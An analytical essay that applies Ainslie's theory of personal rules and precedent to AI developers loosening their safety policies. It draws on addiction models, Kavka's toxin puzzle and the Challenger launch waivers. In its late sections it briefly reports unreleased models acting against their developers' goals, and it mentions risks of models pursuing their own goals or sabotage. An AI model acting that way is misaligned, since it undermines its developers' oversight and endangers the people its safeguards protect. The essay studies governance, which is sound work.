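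Later experiments have not supported the theory well. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried a standard version of the procedure on 2,141 people and found almost no effect. Mark Muraven had already found that people who expected a hard task showed the same loss of self-control as people who had done one, which exhaustion can't explain. Ainslie concludes that if anything runs out, it is people's willingness to go on. Some researchers still defend a small effect. Even if they are right, tiredness alone would not explain why someone stays sober for two years, has one drink, and then drinks for six months.

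A more serious rival explanation doesn't involve beliefs about oneself. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's economic model of addiction (1988), using a substance makes people want it more later. Suppose an ordinary whiskey is worth 48 to the drinker if he was sober last Friday and 53 if he wasn't, while staying sober is still worth 50 on the night. He abstains for years without difficulty. Then a friend opens a rare bottle worth 65 and he drinks. The next Friday an ordinary whiskey is worth 53, so he drinks again, and keeps drinking every week. One lapse has ended his abstinence, although he never thought of it as a precedent. If a snowstorm then keeps him from drinking for one Friday, whiskey is worth 48 again and he goes back to abstaining. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, by contrast, enforced sobriety would have taught him nothing about his will.

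Ainslie agrees that some drugs become more rewarding with use, and thinks that this and a loss of credibility might together fairly be called a disease. The two explanations make different predictions when someone takes a drug without choosing to. If a surgeon gives a former addict morphine, the drug may revive the craving, but it sets no more of a precedent than a cigarette smoked on a researcher's instructions. Direct strengthening is also a less plausible explanation of why resolutions to exercise or save fail, because those lapses leave no craving behind.

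### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Philosophers have tested several of these theories on a puzzle about intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects at midnight that she intends to drink it the next afternoon, she will receive a million dollars by morning. Once the money has arrived, she is free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

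She would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can foresee this at midnight, and *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele, 2021) works from the premise that nobody can intend to do something while convinced that they won't even try. The contract also rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a pledge to give her fortune to a political party she dislikes if she fails to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, so people can't form an intention merely because having it would pay.

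Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, explains that philosophers still disagree about what the toxin puzzle reveals. *On the Rationalist Solution* describes the attempt to show that drinking the toxin is rational as arguably the most popular approach, but argues that it fails. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes the answers of McClennen and David Gauthier. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model whose optimal course of action is irrational, and argues that we can learn about intentions from this failure.

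Ainslie answers that forming an intention puts the credibility of later ones at stake. A person who takes the money and pours the toxin away has learned that her intentions don't last once she has been rewarded for them, and she will trust the next one less. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) applies his early phrase "private side bets" to the puzzle. The contract forbids her to bet with anyone else, but in this account she bets with herself. Suppose avoiding the illness is worth 40 units to her, and being able to rely on her own intentions is worth 100 units over the coming years. If backing out would lose her more than 40 of those 100 units, she has a reason to drink. She can then intend to drink, and she wins the million.

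This may show how an ordinary person could get the money, but it changes the puzzle. Kavka asked whether people can intend to do something they will have no reason to do, and Ainslie supplies a reason. Kavka had already noted that a promise to oneself could help "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, and he stipulates that the person in the story isn't like that. Ainslie could fairly reply that such people aren't strange, since anyone who keeps to a diet is a little like them.

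Even as practical advice, Ainslie's answer has a weakness, because an offer from an eccentric billionaire is unusually easy to treat as an exception. She could pour the toxin away, decide that intentions formed for a brain scanner don't count, and trust herself to keep to her diet as much as before. If she foresees at midnight that she will reason like this, she has nothing at stake and can't form the intention. The million gives her a motive to regard the toxin as a test of her word, but no evidence that it is one. The answer works much better if the billionaire comes back every week. Drinking today then makes next week's intention believable, so next week's million gives her an ordinary reason to drink today.

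### Resolve, suppression and habit

Ainslie used to treat willpower as a single process, in which people stake their future prospects on the present choice. In *Willpower with and without effort*, he calls this process resolve and separates it from suppression and habit. He compares resolve and suppression to two tactics a politician might use to save an unpopular bill. Resolve adds later rewards to the present choice, much as the politician might attach the bill to a more popular one. Suppression keeps a person from weighing the alternative at all, like refusing to let the bill's opponents speak.

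Suppression also keeps a person from changing their mind halfway through a jump over a puddle. It takes effort, while resolve takes effort mainly when an exception looks half-reasonable and the person has to argue about it.

Ainslie distinguishes good habits, which he still regards as products of resolve, from routines. People can change a routine, such as the order in which they get dressed, at any time without losing anything. But a few unexcused omissions can destroy a good habit such as a daily run, even after hundreds of runs, although missing a run because of a storm does no harm. The runner may even feel a rush of pleasure at having an excuse, which suggests that he doesn't run simply because he likes it.

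Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) had 96 volunteers take up a daily habit, such as drinking water with lunch, and found that missing one day made little difference to how automatic the habit became. Ainslie considers such habits close to routines because little depends on them. But some of the volunteers had chosen exercise, which is harder to dismiss as a mere routine.

In a commentary published alongside the article, Monterosso, who had often worked with Ainslie, questioned the assumption that people value a future reward in the same way whatever state they are in now. Suppose two people addicted to opioids want to quit, but either could phone now for heroin to arrive in an hour. One is in withdrawal. The other is comfortable but knows that an injection will bring on withdrawal within the hour. Ainslie's theory implies that they are equally tempted to phone, because the heroin will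 be worth the same to both when it comes. Monterosso thought this unlikely. If present craving distorts the value of later rewards, people would have trouble with temptation even if they discounted exponentially.

Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, accepts that arousal is a separate source of inconsistency, and adds that arousing one appetite can make people impatient for quite different rewards. This weakens the claim that temptation comes from the shape of the discount curve, but the account of personal rules still largely holds. As Monterosso points out, a person who has a craving can still have a reason to protect later abstinence, if they still want to abstain later.

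In *Willpower is overrated*, Inzlicht and Friese (2021) argue that the people who are best at reaching their goals seldom use willpower, and instead avoid temptations and rely on good habits. In one study they cite, people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time. Ainslie replies that good habits result from successful resolve, and that staying away from temptation can take resolve too, since even thinking about a treat is pleasant. He may be right about many habits, but this reply would let him credit resolve with almost any good behavior that looks effortless. To test it, researchers would have to follow people while their habits form and see whether unexcused omissions do more damage than excused ones.

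Massin and Gauchot argue in *Resolve is always effortful* (2021) that Orthodox smokers who feel no urge on the Sabbath have nothing to resist, so habit, not willpower, keeps them from smoking. Ainslie replies that one could argue either way about still calling this resolve. What would happen after one Sabbath cigarette matters more than the name. Abstaining on the next Sabbath should be nearly as easy as before if routine keeps these smokers abstinent, but much harder if resolve does.

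### Objections about introspection, evidence and testing

Few people who refuse a drink would say that they were protecting a precedent. Ainslie replies that people can stake their future conduct on a choice without describing it that way. They may think of the stake as their self-esteem, their relationship with God or the approval of a dead relative. Their excuses are better evidence. Someone who judged each drink on its own merits would only need to want it, yet people who are keeping a rule look for a reason why tonight doesn't count. (An excuse may also simply relieve guilt.)

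An experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann gives the objection some support. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. The participants showed little awareness that they would learn something about the second occasion from what they did on the first. Ainslie answers that nobody had asked the participants to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions.

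A single lapse in a long record also looks like weak evidence. Suppose the drinker has been sober on 100 Fridays and forecasts his chance of staying sober on a future Friday by counting. He adds one to the number of sober Fridays, adds two to the total, and divides. If he abstains tonight, his forecast stays at 0.99, and if he drinks, it falls to 0.98. Looking a year ahead, he loses only 0.2 units by drinking and gains 10. Counting wouldn't deter a beginner either. With no record, his forecast would be 0.67 after a sober Friday and 0.33 after a drink, a gap of about 0.33, and he needs a gap of 0.45 to make abstaining worthwhile.

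But counting assumes that his resolve is the same every week. Suppose he thinks it has a 2% chance of failing in any week. While it lasts he drinks on one Friday in 100, and once it has failed he drinks on nine in ten. If he was sure last week that his resolve was intact and he drinks tonight, the chance that it has failed jumps from 2% to about 65%, however many sober Fridays came before. His forecast for later Fridays is then about 0.41, compared with 0.99 if he abstains. He would lose nearly 13 units by drinking, so he abstains. (These figures ignore the chance that his resolve fails later.)

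A long record therefore offers less protection to people who think their resolve can fail suddenly. In the smoking trial, confidence declined over about ten lapses, which suggests that most people fall somewhere in between. Ainslie thinks that people can repair most breaches by further bargaining, as nations do with treaties. He thinks only a few breaches, perhaps including a recovering alcoholic's first drink, cannot be repaired.

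Abstaining can be good evidence that a drinker is able to refuse, even if he does it partly to impress himself. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), someone who is generous only to feel like an altruist may not be one, but someone who refuses a cigarette to see himself as able to refuse has still refused it.

The objection about testing is harder to answer, because the theory allows the same person to settle into sobriety or into drinking, depending on what he expects. Economists face the same difficulty with bank runs, since a bank can survive or fail depending on what its depositors believe. They can still test their models by changing what people believe and observing what they do. Ainslie argues in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that his theory, too, can be tested indirectly, and he has since proposed a test that uses brain imaging.

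The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, is active when people suppress an urge. Molly Crockett and colleagues found less activity there when men had bound themselves to wait for a better erotic picture than when they had to hold out unaided. Ainslie expects a similar reduction when people bind themselves with a personal rule. He suggests scanning people who don't smoke on the Sabbath, or don't eat meat on Fridays, while they are tempted on different days of the week.

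Researchers could also compare what happens after a single lapse, since the theories make different predictions about it:

| Theory | What keeps the resolution in place | Predicted effect of one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Intertemporal bargaining | The risk of losing later restraint | Lower confidence and possible collapse, unless the person still accepts the excuse |
| Planning | The reasons for the plan and the prospect of regret | Little, as regret should bring the person back |
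| Resolute choice | The advantage of carrying out the best plan | None, as the plan is still best |
| Refusing to reconsider | Keeping the question closed | Further lapses only if the question stays open |
| Valued patterns | The worth of the whole pattern | More damage the longer the unbroken run |
| Limited strength | A supply that rest restores | None after a rest |
| Team reasoning | Taking the view of the whole person | Little, unless the goal is now out of reach |
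| Direct strengthening | A weak craving | A stronger craving, whatever the excuse, until it fades |

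## Waiving an AI safety line for the first time

Companies that build the most capable AI models have also made rules for themselves that outsiders mostly don't enforce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. A typical policy contains safety lines. If a model becomes able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for instance, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. The developer draws the line, judges whether a model has reached it, and can redraw it. (California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such policies, so the rules are at least public.)

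### The argument by analogy

If a safety line works like a personal rule, waiving it once could do damage well beyond the model in question. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer draws a line in advance, when no model is near it and keeping to it costs nothing.
2. Once a model is ready, the reward for crossing the line is close, while the benefit of holding back is distant and uncertain.
3. Staff, rivals and outsiders take the first waiver as a forecast of how the developer will treat later lines.
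4. The developer keeps to a line partly because it would otherwise lose people's confidence in the later ones.
5. After the first waiver there is less confidence to lose, so the developer has less reason to keep to the next line.

This argument relies on an analogy between a company and a person, so it can fail wherever the two differ. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which treats one abandoned commitment as a sign that others will be abandoned, but he bases it on Anthropic's record rather than a theory of willpower. Ainslie made the comparison in the other direction, explaining a person's bargains with himself by pointing to nations that avoid using even one nuclear weapon.

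### Drawing a line before anyone has seen the danger

An AI developer's safety line is harder to define than a drinker's rule against drinking, because the developer has to draw it around abilities that no model has yet shown. Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

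Few safety lines are bright lines. A developer can honestly be unsure whether it has crossed one, and if it wants to release a model, it can easily find a reason to think it hasn't. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

### Competition is not impatience

Unlike the drinker, who changes his mind between morning and evening without learning anything new, a developer close to a release has usually learned a good deal. A rival may have brought out a comparable model, or the promised safeguards may have proved harder to build than expected. Even a perfectly patient company would want to cross its line if every month of delay permanently lost it customers and researchers. Deadlines and excitement may also give the people involved some present bias, but an outsider who sees only that the line moved can't tell whether new facts or bias moved it. Under the test used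 for the drinker's excuses, a change is legitimate if the company would have agreed to it in advance had it known the facts.

This difference could undermine the analogy. Bundling doesn't change what an exponential discounter prefers, so a patient company that gains by waiving one line would also gain by waiving every line like it. Precedent matters only if something other than discounting makes the company's later choices conflict with what it wants now.

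Changes in personnel and in the size of the danger could do this. Suppose that releasing a model without the promised safeguards is worth 10 units to the developer, and that today's executives put the expected harm at 8. They gain 2 by waiving the line. They expect that releasing a later model without safeguards would also be worth 10 but would have an expected harm of 50, so they value keeping the line then at 40. The company may not keep it, because their successors may be under more pressure or care less about harm to outsiders. If waiving the line today cuts the chance of keeping it later from 0.9 to 0.6, today's executives lose an expected 12 units to gain 2. They should keep the line today if waiving it would cut that chance by more than 0.05.

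The figures are invented, and nobody in the example discounts anything. The executives care about precedent because later lines guard against greater harm and because they don't fully trust the people who will decide about those lines. So the conflict in a company can be between different people, whereas in Ainslie's theory it is between one person's preferences at different times.

The example also assumes that today's executives count harm to outsiders as their own loss. When a drinker's rule collapses, he loses his own sober Fridays. A safety line mostly protects people who don't work for the developer, so a company that cared only about its profits might lose little even if nobody ever again believed it would keep its safety lines.

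### Who learns from a waiver

Bratman's objection to Ainslie was that a later self can't punish an earlier one. But others can punish a company that waives a safety line, since employees can resign, customers can leave and lawmakers can intervene. Mowshowitz writes that people's anger at a broken commitment was supposed to enforce it. To that extent a safety line is more like an ordinary promise than a personal rule, and a developer might keep to it for fear of the reaction even if it didn't doubt its own resolve.

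Resignations can also change the company. A drinker who lapses still has the part of him that wanted to stay sober, but a developer that waives a safety line may lose the employees who objected, and those who remain will probably accept the next waiver more easily. The next line would then be weaker even if nobody had changed their mind.

Expectations inside a company can also be self-fulfilling. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as an internal "forcing function" by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and it reports that this worked. To meet its own standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content such as help with weapons. Engineers who expect a line to hold will build the safeguards in time, so the company can keep to the line without much delay. If they expect a waiver, they will work on something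 else, and the safeguards will be missing when the model is ready. This resembles the feedback between a drinker's forecast and his choice. It doesn't depend on how anyone discounts the future, and it is probably the best reason to take the analogy seriously.

### Waivers, rewritings, new readings and exceptions

A developer can get past a line without waiving it. The drinker waives his rule if he accepts that it forbids tonight's whiskey and drinks it anyway. He rewrites the rule if he changes it to allow drinking on Fridays, reinterprets it if he decides that cider never counted as alcohol, and uses a planned exception if he takes one of the two skips he allowed himself in January.

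Waiving a safety line, rewriting it, reinterpreting it or using an exception written in advance can each set a precedent if it gives people a new reason to expect the same again. A waiver nearly always does. Rewriting the line just before it would apply can do as much damage, because people will expect the next line to move at the same point. Reinterpretation is harder to notice, so it may damage confidence less while weakening the line just as much. An exception written in advance should do the least damage, as long as outsiders can check that it applies and it doesn't apply nearly all the time.

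### The launch constraint before Challenger

NASA left an unusually full record of managers repeatedly waiving the same rule. Each space shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, built by Morton Thiokol, with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the maximum Thiokol had calculated, and had begun to erode the second ring.

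The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reported that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy then waived it for every flight, issuing six waivers in a row before the shuttle Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

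Mulloy testified that the constraint was still in force for Challenger and that he had waived it again. There was no record of that waiver because staff had marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called the closure an error. Thiokol had asked for it in December, while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that he had proposed it because he was asked to.

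The trouble began long before the first waiver, although this looks like a rule that collapsed after it. Engineers found the first in-flight O-ring erosion in November 1981. As the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, so flying with damaged O-rings was routine by the time Mulloy imposed the constraint. The problem record for the next flight already listed the damage as "not considered a constraint", according to the Presidential Commission's hearing transcript.

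A drinker who lapses loses confidence in himself, but NASA's managers gained confidence in the O-rings every time a shuttle came home. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which people survive one flight and conclude that the next is less risky. The waivers weakened the constraint by changing what people believed about the danger, and there is little sign that they changed what anyone believed about NASA's willpower.

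The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that managers were knowingly breaking rules. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she reports that the actions the Commission had identified as violations conformed to NASA's procedures. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), she recalled discovering in the archives that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. Mulloy had told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review before each flight and showing that the damage was still within past experience. If so, his waivers were closer to exceptions provided for in advance, though the test had become so easy that every flight passed it.

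Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk. They then analyzed it, found it acceptable, and used that decision as the standard for judging the next case. The damage grew in small steps, and many flights had none, so no single flight gave a clear warning. NASA also needed frequent launches to earn money from commercial satellites. Vaughan thinks this pressure affected both engineers and managers without their consciously trading safety for the schedule.

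Senior managers could have stopped the process, but they relied on summaries from the groups below them. The Presidential Commission found that the two most senior officials in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew of neither the constraint nor the six waivers, and it considered this a breach of NASA's reporting requirements. Vaughan blames "structural secrecy," her term for how the ordinary division of labor keeps people from knowing what others are doing. Either way, a waiver can't lower the expectations of people who never hear about it. Large AI developers have the same problem, which is a reason to publish waivers and send them to the board.

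Challenger is therefore better evidence for a warning about repeated waivers than for a claim about the first one. The constraint also applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two segments of a booster. Mulloy had set no constraint for that joint. Keeping the constraint would still have grounded the shuttle. But people studied these waivers because seven astronauts died, and nobody knows how many similar waivers did no harm.

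### How Anthropic changed its lines

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic doesn't yet match them.

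Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave its reasons openly. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly and the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Another reason, which Williams and Freund mention, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause.

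Anthropic learned some of this from experience, such as how ambiguous the tests would be. It had foreseen the problem of rivals from the start, but within two and a half years its exception for emergencies had become the normal case. As Williams and Freund describe, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, it has needed no exception, because it promises the stronger safeguards only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

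Three smaller changes came closer to the moment of temptation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted a few breaches of its first policy, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said that rushing had made the tests worse. That is plausible, and the breach was trivial, but the company had relaxed a limit after missing it.

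In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models, and put it into effect later that month. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic said that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the dangers were more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards. It could have worked this out when it wrote the standard, and its changelog lists no new discovery. Of all the company's changes, this one looks most like an exception made because the rule was about to apply, though the original requirement may simply have been a mistake that nobody noticed until the company had to meet it.

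The third change concerned AI that does AI research. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could fully do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this line, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the line with a higher one, set at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress itself, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. This was a new reading of the line, or at least a choice between two readings, and the one Anthropic chose probably makes the line harder to reach.

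So a line moved just as a model was approaching it. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to cross the line. The company gave up the trigger, but Version 3.0 keeps part of its purpose by requiring a report on the risks of all the company's public models every three to six months.

### Who lost confidence

As the argument from precedent predicts, such changes made some people doubt later lines. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic did advance it, and people then heard that it had never promised not to. He concludes that the company's new commitments count for something but are really statements of intent. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though this significantly hurts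 the company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another commenter said that people had relied on the policy when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he had said only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never change.

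The image of Ulysses tied to the mast explains much of the disagreement. Semafor (2026) reports that a board member also used it to describe what the new policy avoids. Ulysses' crew kept him tied up whatever he said, but Anthropic's board could always change the earlier policy. That policy was a personal rule, though some people, including some employees, had thought it bound the company as the rope bound Ulysses.

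Ainslie's view is that a breach does the most damage to people who believed the rule would probably hold, and several reactions to Anthropic's change fit this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, wrote that he had never had any faith in the policy, so the change did not disappoint him. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They first reacted negatively, but came to think that openly admitting a constraint was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. Mowshowitz also preferred an open change to a silent one just before a release.

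Habryka had also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By April 2026 the probability had fallen to about 0%, according to Mowshowitz. That is the nearest thing to a measured forecast, but it can't show a loss of trust, because people would expect a commitment the company had deleted to have no force whether or not they trusted the company.

### OpenAI's exception and its decision to pause

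OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provided for an exception in advance. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

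Outsiders can see whether a rival has released a model, so this exception is easier to check than one based on OpenAI's own opinion of the danger. But OpenAI decides what counts as "high-risk" and "comparable". There is also no limit on how often it can use the exception. A drinker whose rule allows two exceptions a year has none left after the second, while a developer with a dozen rivals may find that at least one of them meets the condition most of the time.

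In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published ratings of nine AI companies by seven outside reviewers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat the grades with caution. But anyone can check the finding about commitments by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

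Then, on 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, and slowed the model's release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were also showing various degrees of misalignment, meaning they acted against the goals their developers intended. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

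OpenAI had weakened its commitments but still held back some of its work. This counts against the simple view that each loosened line makes the next one easier to ignore, and against the idea that competition makes it impossible for one developer to slow down alone. But OpenAI continued the rest of its work, so the pause was probably a much smaller sacrifice than waiting a year for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. It is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a harder commitment, just as a drinker learns little about his willpower from refusing a warm beer. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

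### Precedent, pressure or learning?

None of the changes described here is clearly a waiver of a major safety line, in which a developer admits that a line in force covers a model and goes ahead anyway. Developers may rarely need to waive a line, because they can rewrite it first. The argument about first waivers therefore remains largely untested, but it can extend to rewritings, and there it has two rivals. All the developers may be responding to the same competition, or they may be correcting lines that they drew badly. The three explanations predict different things:

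| Explanation | When a developer should loosen a line | What should happen after it keeps a costly one |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | After loosening earlier lines, even if its rivals haven't changed | It finds later lines easier to keep |
| Shared pressure | When rivals catch up, whatever its own record | It still gives way when rivals catch up |
| Learning | When evidence shows that the line was in the wrong place | It keeps or changes the next line according to the evidence |

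Shared pressure explains the most with the fewest assumptions. Four competitors weakened similar commitments, and Anthropic named competition as its main reason. The companies may also have copied one another, which would be a kind of precedent that personal rules lack. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, OpenAI added a similar one six months later, and Williams and Freund fear that others will use Anthropic's latest change as an excuse. The order of events is as consistent with a common cause as with copying.

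There is also some evidence that developers changed their rules because they learned, since not every change made the rules looser. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve who conducts them. But if developers were only correcting mistakes, they should find about as many lines that were too lax as too strict, and the reviewers found that the commitment to pause had only become looser.

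Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead can test whether competition was the real obstacle to keeping its safety lines. If the company is well ahead and finds new reasons to go on, competition can't be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz thought in April that Anthropic was arguably in the lead already. But the promise applies only to highly capable models and requires clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, so Anthropic can easily dispute that the condition holds.

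Internal documents would be even better evidence. In February 1985, a one-page chart for NASA's senior managers justified the next launch by referring to the review of an earlier flight, which showed investigators that one acceptance had become a reason for another. If someone at an AI developer proposes to relax a line and cites the last time the company did so, precedent is influencing the proposal. It probably isn't if they cite a rival's release or a new test result, although people may give better reasons than their real ones.

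Researchers could also measure the forecasts directly. Well before a model is ready, they could ask employees and independent forecasters how likely the developer is to keep its next safety line if it keeps the current one, and how likely if it waives the current one. They would ask again after the decision. If precedent matters, the two initial estimates should differ widely, and confidence should fall after a waiver even when no rival has released anything new.
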